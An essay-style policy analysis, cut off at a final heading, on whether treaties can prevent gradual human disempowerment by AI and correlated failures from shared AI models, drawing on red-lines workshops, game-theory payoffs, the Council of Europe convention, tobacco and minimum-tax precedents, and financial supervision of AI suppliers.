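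Even people who want to protect humans from AI disagree about what laws this requires. *AI Rights for Human Safety*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, argues for letting AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damages, because regular trade would make peace more attractive than conflict to both humans and AIs. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* instead recommends preventing independent AI populations that can trade, copy themselves and cover their own costs from emerging.

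### Why each step looks like a gain

Governments gain from nearly every step towards gradual disempowerment, whereas they gain nothing when a stranger builds a pathogen. Kulveit and colleagues describe several of the incentives. A human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI system for the cost of the computing power. Employers must pay taxes and follow minimum wage and safety rules for human workers, but they face few equivalent costs for AI. Firms that expect to automate a job also have less reason to train people for it, which makes it easier to justify handing more work to AI.

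Duvenaud expects cheap services, and he expects politicians with AI advisers to represent their voters more effectively for a while. If a tax authority caught twice as much fraud with half the staff, the minister could announce both figures. The state would also need its officials, and eventually its citizens, a little less, but that change would not appear in any budget.

Some people would consider handing decisions to AI a benefit. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* argues that people are often selfish and incompetent, so refusing to hand decisions to AI that reliably served human interests could be a grave mistake. *Who's in Charge?* holds that deferring to an AI is harmful only through its effects, such as a distorted view of reality.

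States have sometimes agreed to give up useful things. Under the Montreal Protocol, they agreed to phase out refrigerants and other useful chemicals, and manufacturers found substitutes. But a state that insists on human officials instead of AI gets slower work and higher costs for as long as it does so.

### What the red-lines workshops converged on

The best evidence of what people from different countries consider intolerable comes from workshops that the red-lines campaign held after its launch. There were six in as many months, in New York, London, Singapore, Delhi and Paris. According to the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, the same six risks surfaced independently at every one:

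- help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over AI systems
- offensive cyber capabilities
- lethal autonomous weapons
- mass manipulation
- harm to children

Neither gradual disempowerment nor correlated failure is on the list.

The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* describes in detail the London workshop, a closed session of the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law on 4 December 2025. At the workshop, 76 experts from government, industry, universities and civil society in 16 countries worked in facilitated groups. The Future Society's staff then analysed anonymised transcripts. The red lines in the resulting document had notable support, but not full consensus.

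The London participants also raised two subjects that are missing from the campaign's list of six, and both come close to diffuse risks. On AI control of critical infrastructure, they discussed letting AI recommend actions but never carry them out without a human. They expected some governments to resist strict limits because slow adoption would make them less prosperous. On human rights and justice, they discussed barring AI from deciding criminal punishments and giving people a way to contest any AI decision that materially affects their lives. These measures would keep people involved in state decisions, which is much of what Kulveit and colleagues want to protect.

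Participants also discussed harms that build up slowly. They worried that systems designed to hold children's attention could stunt their social development, and that systems with intimate knowledge of their users could steer the beliefs of whole populations. They recommended testing products aimed at children as strictly as medicines. They also wanted monitoring to continue after release for any system with many users. One proposed red line would keep a system off the market if it could shift beliefs or create emotional attachments on a scale that threatened the autonomy of a large proportion of users.

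The experts disagreed about what counts as "material" manipulation and how to prove that an AI system had caused a particular psychological harm. Several warned that governments that wait for the "quantifiable evidence" industry demands may never address systemic harms. This warning is reasonable and applies even more strongly to gradual disempowerment, for which researchers still lack basic measures. But many participants also feared that red lines would be purely symbolic without technical verification. Verification would require someone to measure whether a system's influence had reached the forbidden scale. Governments can act before the evidence is complete, but they need a way to find out whether their rule works.

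Manipulation and harm to children are on the list even though they are contested, slow and hard to prove, so being contested does not by itself keep a risk out of an agreement. But unlike gradual disempowerment, these harms involve a product that a regulator can test and victims the public can easily imagine.

The choice of participants and the question put to them probably explain much of the convergence. The Future Society, which helps to run the campaign, describes the groups as "curated" and built the session on the campaign's earlier work, so the six workshops were not independent tests. The organisers asked participants to identify risks that should never be permitted. An expert who was very worried about gradual disempowerment would have had little to propose, because hardly anyone would permanently forbid, for example, a freight company to let software choose its suppliers. All six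 risks also appear among the campaign's published examples of red lines, although the organisers have updated that page since the launch and may have drawn on the workshops.

The guest lists limit what the result can show about governments. The campaign names representatives from the European Union, the United Kingdom, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada, Denmark and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency. It mentions researchers from American AI companies and from companies in "the East", but no American or Chinese officials. The workshops are decent evidence that many informed people find the six risks intolerable, but very weak evidence that they would tolerate the risks left out. A better test would ask people the campaign did not select which slow changes they would want governments to work together to prevent.

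### What human influence means in different political systems

Suppose a draft treaty required states to keep AI "under meaningful human control". In a democracy, a loss of human influence would include citizens losing their power to vote a government out, take it to court and organise against it. A one-party state could read the same words as a duty to keep AI under the party's control, and could fulfil that duty completely while its citizens lost whatever leverage they had.

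Some governments might welcome a loss of human influence. Duvenaud told Wiblin that if 30% or 40% of the population had no job and plenty of time to protest, governments would restrict protest to survive. The ruling party of a one-party state might regard a quieter population as an achievement, though an elected government would at least have to explain why the restrictions were not a harm.

The contrast between one-party and elected governments is not absolute. A party leadership could lose control itself if its officials came to depend on systems that nobody at the top understood. Elected governments can also promise human oversight without providing much of it. Participants at the Athens Roundtable expected governments and AI companies to present superficial human oversight as sufficient, arguing that they had to beat China.

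States have already agreed to wording that they can interpret differently. In 2021 all 193 members of UNESCO approved a recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. China, which has one of the world's largest networks of public cameras, was among them. The recommendation is not binding, and each government can decide that its own cameras do not amount to mass surveillance.

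### Agreeing on a rule without agreeing on the reasons

Governments with different motives can still agree on a useful treaty. In 1995, the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote about "incompletely theorized agreements", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. For example, two judges with incompatible theories of free speech can agree that the police should not have arrested a particular speaker. Sunstein also described the reverse case, in which people endorse a principle such as equality but disagree about what it requires. Constitutions contain many such principles, and courts work out the details.

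A promise to preserve human influence would be a principle of that sort, and rival powers would not trust any court to interpret it. Narrower rules have better prospects. In 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. They could agree without sharing a view of democracy because each country is safer if the other's weapons stay under human control. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* suggests extending this logic, so that each state insists on human control of its adversary's military systems. A human officer can refuse a disastrous order, and it is unclear whether an AI system would allow such a refusal.

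Governments could also support some civilian rules for different reasons. If a treaty allowed only human judges to impose prison sentences, a democracy might sign it to protect defendants and a one-party state to keep the courts answerable to the party. Both might agree to keep enough trained staff to run the power grid without AI, one because it fears accidents and the other because it fears war. A right to challenge automated welfare decisions is harder to agree on, because a ruling party that dislikes legal challenges to its officials has no reason of its own to want that right.

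New cases would cause further trouble. The parties would have to decide whether the rule about judges covered parole, or a judgment that software drafted and a judge signed after thirty seconds. Inspectors would struggle to detect the latter anyway. States can decide such cases by asking what the rule is for, but only if they agree on its purpose. Otherwise they will extend it in different ways, and AI is likely to produce new cases faster than nuclear weapons did.

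The rules that both kinds of state would sign mostly keep some human in charge, but do much less to ensure that most people have a say. A country could obey all of them and still end up with a few hundred people directing machines on everyone else's behalf. Nuclear restraint also differs from most civilian rules in that each side can see how it benefits when the other complies. It is less obvious what China or Denmark would gain if the other let welfare claimants appeal to a human official.

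## Whether these risks are domestic matters

If neither China nor Denmark benefits when the other has human officials deal with welfare claimants, the two have no reason to negotiate over it. Many of the choices behind gradual disempowerment seem to be of this kind. Each country has its own laws on dismissing workers, taxing companies, paying benefits and letting ministries use software. National politicians answer to voters for these laws, can adapt them to local conditions and can repeal a bad one next year, whereas changing a treaty means persuading the other parties. On this view, an international agreement would interfere in domestic policy without benefiting any country.

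Leicht, in *The Early Death of International AI Governance*, makes a similar point about the United States. On most issues, American politicians who wanted to change how companies deploy AI could do so through state or federal institutions, so they need little from other governments. But Leicht accepts that countries acting alone are unlikely to deal with large harms that spill over borders, or with destabilising races. The objection therefore depends on how much one country's use of AI affects other countries.

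### Why restraint might fail in one country alone

Kulveit and colleagues think the effect is large. The protections they consider include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, limits on AI ownership of assets, and taxes on AI revenue to pay for human participation in important sectors. They admit such measures often sacrifice economic value, so if only some countries adopted them, the most powerful economies might be those whose people had the least influence. They expect the same pressure on governments, since a state that relied on humans for defence, economic planning or regulation could fall behind one that did not.

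The argument holds only if a country that falls behind also loses the ability or the will to keep its protections, for example because investors leave, voters want their neighbours' incomes or a stronger state threatens it. Falling slightly behind would not have this effect. Small countries have kept expensive welfare systems for decades beside larger, less generous countries.

A simple example from game theory shows what a treaty could add when each state's result depends on what the other chooses. Two states each decide whether to keep humans in charge of important decisions (restraint) or hand those decisions to AI wherever it is cheaper (abandonment). The invented numbers below represent how well each government thinks its country does, counting both wealth and human influence. State A's result comes first in each cell.

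**Competitive case**

| | B restrains | B abandons |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 8, 8 | 3, 10 |
| **A abandons** | 10, 3 | 5, 5 |

If B shows restraint, A gets 8 by doing the same and 10 by abandoning restraint. If B abandons restraint, A gets 3 by keeping to it and 5 by abandoning it too. A therefore does better by abandoning restraint whatever B does, and B's government can reason the same way. Both end up with 5, although each could have had 8. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and the result is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own choice. *Escaping the Multipolar Trap in Global Climate Negotiations* (Thiessen, Bunzl and Beaumont, 2026) describes a version with many states, in which none can safely move first.

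A treaty could move both states from 5 to 8, but a promise alone would not be enough, because each would still gain 2 by breaking it. Suppose the treaty allowed other members to impose a loss of 3 on a state that cheated, perhaps by restricting trade. Each state would then get 7 by cheating and 8 by complying. If the members expected to catch only one cheat in four, the penalty would have to exceed 8 to deter cheating.

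The threat of retaliation might deter cheating even without a formal penalty. A state that cheated would get 10 for one year, then 5 every year after the other state began cheating too. Complying would be better for any government that valued each year at least 40% as much as the year before. This assumes that the other state notices within a year. Retaliation would also come too late if a year's head start in automation brought a permanent advantage.

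The case for a treaty disappears if each state's result depends only on its own choice.

**Independent case**

| | B restrains | B abandons |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 8, 8 | 8, 5 |
| **A abandons** | 5, 8 | 5, 5 |

Here A's payoff is 8 from restraint and 5 from abandonment, whatever B does. Both governments will choose restraint without coordinating. If B's government cared more about cheap administration and valued abandonment at 9, a treaty that held it to restraint would lower B's payoff by 1 and leave A's unchanged.

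The competitive case also depends on governments agreeing that human influence is worth some sacrifice. Two governments that shared Barnett's relaxed view of a peaceful decline might value mutual abandonment at 9 each, and would then prefer the outcome they were already heading for. The result also depends on the payoff of 3 for a state that stays restrained while its rival abandons its protections. If that payoff were 6, the state would do better to keep its protections than to follow its rival and get 5. How much a restrained country loses is a question of fact, and the answer probably differs a great deal between sectors.

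### Where countries compete

Military use fits the competitive case best, since a force that waits for human approval may lose to one that does not. Industries that sell across borders also fit, though less closely. If a freight company in one country pays ten people to check its software's choice of suppliers, and a foreign rival pays nobody, customers may choose the rival for its lower prices. Countries also compete over taxes on AI profits, because a company can often choose where to report its profits.

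Courts, schools, police forces and welfare offices are much closer to the case where each country can act independently. A Danish benefits office doesn't compete with a Chinese one for claimants. Suppose a country with a national income of €400 billion spent €200 million a year on human review of benefit decisions. That is 0.05% of its income, too little to noticeably affect investment or military strength.

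Many small costs could still add up. If restraint throughout the economy held growth to 2% a year while an equally large rival grew at 4%, the rival's economy would be about twice the size after 35 years. A government might then worry about its security even though no single rule had harmed it. The rules together could therefore be more than a domestic matter even if each one alone is not, but only if restraint slows growth year after year. A rule that imposes a fixed cost, like the benefits review, would never produce such a gap.

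Countries also affect each other in ways unrelated to competition. Leicht suggests that economic disruption and inequality could cause mass migration, which governments have dealt with through regional treaties before. A persuasive AI companion that one country permits can reach users in another that would rather ban it, and countries that depend on the same AI provider are exposed to the same faults, even if their labour laws differ.

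This is a problem for the narrow duties that seemed most promising because they were clear. Foreign governments have little stake in whether welfare officials catch planted errors, but they have a much larger stake in military and industrial automation, where states are least willing to accept limits.

### Evidence that AI rules move investment or power

Nobody has shown that a country lost investment or power because it required humans to make certain decisions. Kulveit and colleagues support their argument with historical scholarship, including work by MacInnes and colleagues, who hold that competition strongly affects how far states support human flourishing. Kulveit and colleagues give no figures on companies or capital moving in response to AI rules. Such figures would be hard to produce, since few of these rules are old enough to study and AI investment also depends on electricity,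 chips and skilled staff.

Evidence from other fields is mixed. The average corporate tax rate worldwide fell from about 40% in 1980 to under 25% by 2021, partly because governments competed for investment and reported profits. Environmental rules seem to have had less influence on where companies do business. A 2017 review by Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato found only small effects on trade and plant location, mainly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy.

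One likely reason for the difference is that accountants can move profits by changing contracts between subsidiaries, while moving a steelworks is slow and expensive. Uses of AI also differ in how easily they can move. A company can run a model abroad and sell its output at home, but a hospital or a welfare office has to stay near the people it serves. If the comparison holds, competitive pressure should be strongest on taxes on AI companies and on services delivered over the internet, and weak in most public administration.

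Governments act as if other countries' AI rules affect them. Leicht describes the United States denouncing foreign attempts to regulate its AI companies, including the EU's AI Act, and having some success in obstructing them. This shows that American officials care about European rules, but it doesn't show whether the rules moved any investment. Still, the fear of losing investment can weaken a law just as much when it is mistaken. A minister who wrongly believes that requiring human oversight will drive companies away may drop the requirement, and a treaty that also bound neighbouring countries could remove that worry.

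### The Council of Europe's convention on AI

Governments have already negotiated a treaty about how they use AI at home. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states separate from the EU, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention covers the use of AI by public authorities and by companies acting for them (Council of Europe, 2024). States that join must take measures to protect democratic institutions, the separation of powers and people's ability to form opinions freely. Where an AI system could significantly affect human rights, people must be able to get enough information to contest decisions based on it, and to complain to an authority. Each state must also assess whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

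The convention has broad exemptions. It does not cover national defence or most research on systems not yet available for use. States also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security, though those activities must still respect international law. Each state must address the risks from other private companies but may choose how. Norway has declared that it will apply the convention's principles to companies, while Ukraine has chosen "other appropriate measures". The EU will rely on its AI Act. The convention mentions employment only in its preamble, among the wider risks it encourages states to consider.

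The first two published drafts went further than later versions, according to Stoyanova's (2025) comparison in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. They would have regulated companies directly and given people a right to human review, but negotiators removed both provisions in the July 2023 draft. Civil society groups blamed the participation of non-member states such as the United States. The governments' positions are confidential, so nobody outside the talks can check this claim.

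Choosing a framework convention also left states more discretion. According to Stoyanova, the 2020 feasibility study gave three reasons for stating broad principles: detailed duties might be premature, more states would be willing to join, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

Even this loose version has attracted few firm commitments. In late October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, but not China. Only the EU had ratified it, on 15 May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, as Stoyanova notes, and at least three must come from member states of the Council of Europe. More than two years after opening for signature, it was still four short, and at least three of those four must come from member states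 because the EU is not one.

Once the convention is in force, each party will have to report to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that. Each must also give an independent national body the powers and resources to oversee compliance. The convention creates no international inspectorate and sets no penalties. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* reported that commentators had complained about loopholes and the lack of enforcement.

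The convention weakens the claim that treaties should not govern how a state runs its courts or ministries. Since 1950, human rights treaties have dealt with how states treat their own people, and governments with very different legal systems were willing to extend that tradition to AI. The convention does far less to answer Kulveit and colleagues' worry. Negotiators dropped the right to human review, which would have done most to keep people involved in decisions, and the convention excludes defence, where competition is fiercest. A government that feared falling behind a rival would find little in the convention to restrain that rival.

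### The tobacco convention

Smoking is a less obvious subject for a treaty than AI, because smokers mostly harm themselves, the people around them and their own country's health service. That is close to the independent case. Yet in 2003 the member states of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC), which places extensive requirements on domestic policy. Parties must put health warnings on at least 30% of the main faces of a cigarette packet, ban tobacco advertising as far as their constitutions allow, and protect people from smoke in workplaces and public places. The convention only recommends using tax to reduce smoking, and it confirms each state's sovereign right to set its own tax policy.

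Nearly every country has joined the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC), but compliance is uneven. The treaty's secretariat expected reports from 183 parties in 2025 and received 129. According to the WHO (2025), 6.1 billion people live under at least one tobacco measure that meets its best-practice standard, but 40 countries have no such measure and only four have the full set.

Estimates of the convention's effect on smoking vary. Hagen, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), in *Report Reveals that Tobacco Control Treaty Progress is Slipping*, credit it with 118 million fewer tobacco users. They also warn that progress has slowed and that countries will miss a key target for reducing tobacco use. It is difficult to know how many of those 118 million people would have quit, or never started, without a treaty. Steven Hoffman and colleagues (*BMJ*, 2019) found that global cigarette consumption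 was already falling before 2003 and that the rate of decline did not change significantly afterwards.

The payoff tables treat each state as a single decision-maker, so they leave out some of the reasons governments had for the tobacco control treaty. A health minister may have to overcome opposition from a finance minister, a farming region and a well-funded industry, and an international duty gives the minister an argument and a deadline. It can also help a small country defend its rules against a large company. Philip Morris challenged Uruguay's packaging rules before an international tribunal and lost in 2016. The arbitrators drew on the treaty in judging that the rules were reasonable.

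An AI treaty could help in the same way. If a small state required human review of welfare decisions and a foreign software supplier claimed the rule broke a trade or investment agreement, the state could cite a shared international standard. This is a good reason for a treaty to include some duties in the independent case, where competition gives no reason to include them.

Tobacco is an easier subject for an international agreement for two reasons. Decades of medical research had established the harm before negotiations began, whereas the evidence for gradual disempowerment is thin. Also, no government expected more smoking to make it richer or stronger than its rivals, as some do with AI.

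### The global minimum tax

The global minimum corporate tax directly addresses competition between states. In October 2021, more than 130 countries and territories agreed on a 15% minimum for multinational groups with annual revenue of at least €750 million. They negotiated through the OECD, an economic cooperation organisation of mostly rich countries. No country had to introduce the tax, but each accepted that others could.

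The agreement makes it pointless to undercut the minimum. Suppose a German group earns €100 million in a country that taxes profits at 5%. That country collects €5 million, and Germany can collect the other €10 million needed to reach the 15% minimum. The group saves nothing by reporting its profits there, so the low-tax country might as well raise its rate and collect the €10 million itself. If the group's home country does not collect the difference, other countries where the group operates can do so under a backup rule. The participating countries have therefore reduced the reward for abandonment described in the competitive case, without needing the low-tax country's consent.

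The EU, the United Kingdom, Japan and others passed laws to carry out the agreement, and most of the rules took effect from 2024. Several low-tax countries introduced their own 15% minimum tax to keep the revenue at home. The United States did not adopt the rules. In January 2025 President Trump declared that the agreement had no force there, and members of Congress then proposed extra taxes on investors from countries that applied the rules to American companies. They dropped the proposal after the other G7 governments agreed in June to exempt those companies, and the wider group of countries adopted the exemption in January 2026.

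The agreement has survived even though the exemption leaves the United States, its largest economy, partly outside it. Other countries may no longer top up the tax that US-based groups pay on profits earned elsewhere, on the grounds that the United States has its own minimum taxes. An American group still pays 15% in a country that has a local minimum tax. But if it earns €100 million in a country that charges 5% and has no such minimum, no foreign government can collect the €10 million that would bring its tax up to 15%.

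This is a close precedent for taxes on AI profits and a partial one for rules on human oversight. A country can require any insurer that sells policies there to have a person review rejected claims, wherever the insurer is based. The EU's AI Act already covers foreign companies that place AI systems on the European market. Such rules protect customers at home and remove foreign competitors' advantage in that market. They are harder to administer than a minimum tax, because an auditor can calculate a company's tax rate from its accounts but has no similar figure for how much its staff still decide.

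The American exemption would be more damaging in an AI agreement. Other countries could still insist on human review of services sold within their borders, just as they still collect a local minimum tax from American groups. But they could not stop an exempt power from automating its own industries and armed forces, and that advantage would put the most pressure on other countries to follow.

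## Correlated failures as a separate case

Gradual disempowerment is hard to negotiate over in large part because states compete with each other. But no country gains an advantage from a correlated failure that stops its own hospitals, banks and airports at once. Although correlated failures have equally diffuse origins, they leave evidence such as dates, contracts and error logs, and financial supervisors already spend a good deal of time on them.

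### Three ways to fail together

Institutions can fail together through a shared outage, a shared error or herding. In a shared outage, a provider stops working and all its customers lose the service at once, even if its model made no errors. If a thousand clinics used one company's software to pick out urgent cases, an outage would force staff at all of them to go back to doing it by hand on the same day.

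In a shared error, the service keeps running but gives every customer the same wrong answer. A fraud detector might mistake a new style of payslip for a forgery, and every lender using it would turn away the same honest applicants. Such errors are harder to notice because the software appears to work normally and each lender's results look much like its competitors'.

Herding occurs when similar models react to a shock in the same way and make it worse. Suppose share prices fall by 1%, and investment funds' models respond by selling enough to push prices down by a further fraction $f$ of that fall. The second fall triggers more selling, and so on, so the total fall is

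$$1\% \times (1 + f + f^2 + \dots) = \frac{1\%}{1-f}$$

If the funds use varied models, some will buy while others sell, and $f$ might be 0.5, which turns the 1% fall into a 2% fall. If the models are so alike that $f$ rises to 0.8, the same shock becomes a 5% fall. This can happen without any model malfunctioning, and each sale may be prudent for the fund that makes it.

Outages, shared errors and herding need different remedies. A second supplier protects a bank from an outage at the first, but from a shared error only if the two suppliers' models make different mistakes. Herding could continue even if every fund had its own supplier, so exchanges limit it in other ways, such as halting trading after a steep fall.

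### Ten banks and one model

Suppose each of ten banks uses a lending model that has a 1% chance in any year of failing badly enough to stop the bank making loans. If each bank has its own model and the failures are independent, the chance that all ten models fail in the same year is $0.01^{10}$, or $10^{-20}$. If all ten banks rent the same model, a single failure stops them all, so the chance is 1%.

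| In any one year | Ten independent models | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of banks affected | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance that at least one bank is affected | 9.6% | 1% |
| Chance that at least two are affected | 0.4% | 1% |
| Chance that all ten are affected | $10^{-20}$ | 1% |

A supervisor who examined the banks one at a time would see no difference between separate models and a shared one, since each bank has the same 1% annual risk either way. Sharing a model even makes trouble-free years more common. But if all ten banks stop lending at once, their customers can't turn to another of the ten, as they could if only one stopped. If one failure causes 1 unit of harm and harm grows with the square of the number of banks affected, ten simultaneous failures are a hundred times as bad as one, and the expected harm per year is 0.109 units with separate models and 1 unit with a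 shared one.

Each bank might still prefer a shared model. Suppose the shared model fails in only 0.2% of years, because its developer can afford better testing. Every bank then cuts its own risk by four-fifths. The expected harm falls from 1 unit to 0.2, which is still almost twice as much as with ten less reliable models. No single bank bears that extra harm, so none has a reason to pay for a less reliable model of its own.

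The figure of $10^{-20}$ is unrealistically low because banks with separate models still share power grids, payment systems and recessions. Partial dependence is dangerous too. If half of each bank's 1% risk came from a component that all ten used and half from its own software, the chance of all ten failing would still be about 0.5%.

### How often different models make the same mistakes

Computer scientists call widespread reliance on one algorithm a monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop that one disease can wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a shared algorithm can do harm even without a shock, whereas the comparison with farming suggests that it does badly only after one.

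In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can have its own human evaluator rank the candidates, or use an algorithm that is more accurate than either evaluator but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest candidate on its list who is still available. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that if the errors in the rankings meet two conditions, then for any level of evaluator accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm does better to use, whatever the other firm does, even though the two firms would hire better people on average if both used their evaluators.

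When two firms use the same algorithm to rank candidates, they can make worse hires overall because the firm that hires second has to take the algorithm's second choice. With its own ranking, that firm would often have a different first choice, perhaps a good candidate the other firm had overlooked. Both firms can therefore end up worse off, like two states that both abandon restraint. The loss disappears if the algorithm is close to perfect, since both firms then hire the best people available.

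The proof shows that such losses are possible but does not establish that they are common or large. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in one kind of hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. It leaves several other models of monoculture for future work.

Firms could avoid a monoculture by buying from different vendors, provided that the vendors' models differ. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested this by measuring how often two models chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question when both were wrong. Among 349 language models answering 12,032 questions on one public leaderboard, this happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. Among 71 models answering 14,042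 questions on another leaderboard, it happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% at random.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed on more of their mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. In one case, a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models.

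More recent studies point the same way. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the forecasts of three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, compared with the usual 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. One of the three, GPT-4o, is now an old model, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (October 2026) found much the same. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models gave 84.3% correct answers, while the best single model gave 90.5%. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one of the 15 had the right answer, but the vote often went against it.

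A hospital that checked one model's diagnosis against another's would therefore get less reassurance than it might expect. But these figures measure how alike the mistakes are, so they can rise even as shared errors become rarer. Suppose two models are both wrong in 10% of cases and give the same wrong answer in half of those, so they share an error in 5% of all cases. If their successors are both wrong in 2% of cases and give the same wrong answer in 80% of those, they share an error in 1.6% of all cases. Multiple-choice tests also can't show whether the remaining errors are the kind that would close a bank.

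Kim and colleagues also simulated a labour market, using real CVs and job descriptions. Each firm ranked the applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose at random, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of that gap is harmless, because the firms were all filling the same job and good assessors would reject the same unsuitable applicants. Twenty perfect assessors would agree completely and leave 75% without an interview. The simulation shows how strongly the models agree, but not how many of the rejected applicants deserved an interview.

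### Two outages and a stock market crash

Large shared outages have already happened, though AI did not cause the best-known ones. On 19 July 2024 the American company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to its security software for Windows. The update required 21 items of data but the software supplied only 20, and the computers crashed. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines went down, less than 1% of all Windows machines. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed operations. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, and Delta Air Lines alone cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days.

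On 18 November 2025 Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for about a fifth of the world's websites, had an outage. A database change had doubled the size of a file used by a machine-learning model that classifies website visitors as people or bots, and the software that read the file crashed because it could not handle the extra length. The model's classifications did not cause the crash. For about three hours many people could not reach ChatGPT or its competitor Claude. A company that paid for Claude as a backup to ChatGPT could have lost both at once, because both services relied on Cloudflare.

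Both cases are good evidence that one supplier's mistake can stop unrelated organisations in many countries. They are not evidence of shared errors, since no model gave a wrong answer that people then acted on. They also show how much recovery depends on people. During the CrowdStrike failure, some airline staff in India wrote boarding passes by hand, which worked because they still knew how to check in a passenger without the computer.

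The best evidence for herding is older than modern AI. In October 1987 the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6% in a day. The presidential commission that investigated partly blamed portfolio insurance, a strategy that required large investors to sell as prices fell. Many of them followed similar rules, so they tried to sell at the same time. Language models might produce similar behaviour, or they might react to news in more varied ways than those simple rules allowed.

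### What financial supervisors can require

The G20 countries set up the Financial Stability Board after the 2008 crisis to watch for risks that could spread across borders. In its report on AI, the Financial Stability Board (2024) listed dependence on outside suppliers and correlated market behaviour among the weaknesses that AI might make worse.

The Financial Stability Board surveyed its members for *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) and received 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Supervisors had made the most progress in tracking dependence on suppliers, often because they already had rules about outsourcing. Only a few collected any data on whether AI was making markets move together. Supervisors also used different definitions of AI, which made it hard to compare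 countries.

The same report divides the supply chain for generative AI into five layers: chips, cloud computing, training data, trained models and applications. Two banks with different applications may therefore depend on the same model, and two banks with different models may depend on the same cloud. The report notes that open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, can reduce this dependence because a bank can run them on its own machines. That would help in an outage but not with shared errors, because every bank that downloaded the model would have the same flaws in its copy.

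In 2026 the Financial Stability Board moved from monitoring to advice. Its consultation draft, *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), warned that common models, data or infrastructure could lead to herding and deepen a market crisis, and that suppliers may replace the model behind a service without properly telling their customers. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reported that the final version, published on 15 October, recommended 12 practices. One asks institutions to manage their dependence on AI suppliers, including how concentrated the supply chain is and how they would keep operating if a supplier failed.

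The Board's decisions create no legal obligations, and it presents the practices as a menu, not as an international standard. The law firm Orrick (2026) pointed out that the Board did not develop them to deal with the risks of the most advanced models, though some would help. The Board's chair, Andrew Bailey, expressed more concern about those models in a letter to G20 finance ministers in August. He urged firms and technology companies to prepare for disruption that hits many firms at once through shared technology, according to Martin (2026), in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’*. The Express Tribune's *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says* (2026) reported that he also warned that G20 countries lack systems for managing the release of advanced models. Bailey was mainly worried about cyberattacks, which could exploit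 the same shared technology that makes accidental outages so widespread.

The EU has gone further with a binding law, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers, investment firms and other financial companies since January 2025. They must keep registers of their technology contracts, assess whether they rely too heavily on one supplier, and plan how they would leave a supplier that supports an important function. The three EU supervisory authorities, for banking, insurance and markets, used those registers to identify which suppliers the whole sector depended on and how easily customers could replace them. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes the process, in which suppliers could respond before the final decision on whether to designate them as critical.

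The authorities published the first list, of 19 names, on the day of the Cloudflare outage. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* notes that it included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. It did not include Cloudflare, CrowdStrike or any company whose main business is developing AI models. Banks can buy such models through the big cloud companies, so the overseers may reach some of them indirectly.

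RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* explains that each critical supplier has a lead overseer from one of the three authorities, who can demand documents and carry out inspections. A supplier that refuses may have to pay up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay, for up to six months. But the overseer can only recommend how to fix a weakness, and the supplier has 60 days to accept the recommendation or explain why it won't. If the risk remains serious, national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to suspend or end their use of the service. This threat is powerful against a small supplier but less credible against a cloud company that half the sector could not leave within a month.

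Outside finance, the arrangements are weaker, even in the EU. The NIS2 directive sets cybersecurity duties for hospitals, power companies and cloud providers, among others. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks and report serious incidents. But neither law provides hospitals or ministries with an equivalent of DORA's overseers, who use financial firms' contracts to identify suppliers whose failure could bring down the sector. The Financial Stability Board's remit is also limited to finance.

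### Correlated failure against the five tests

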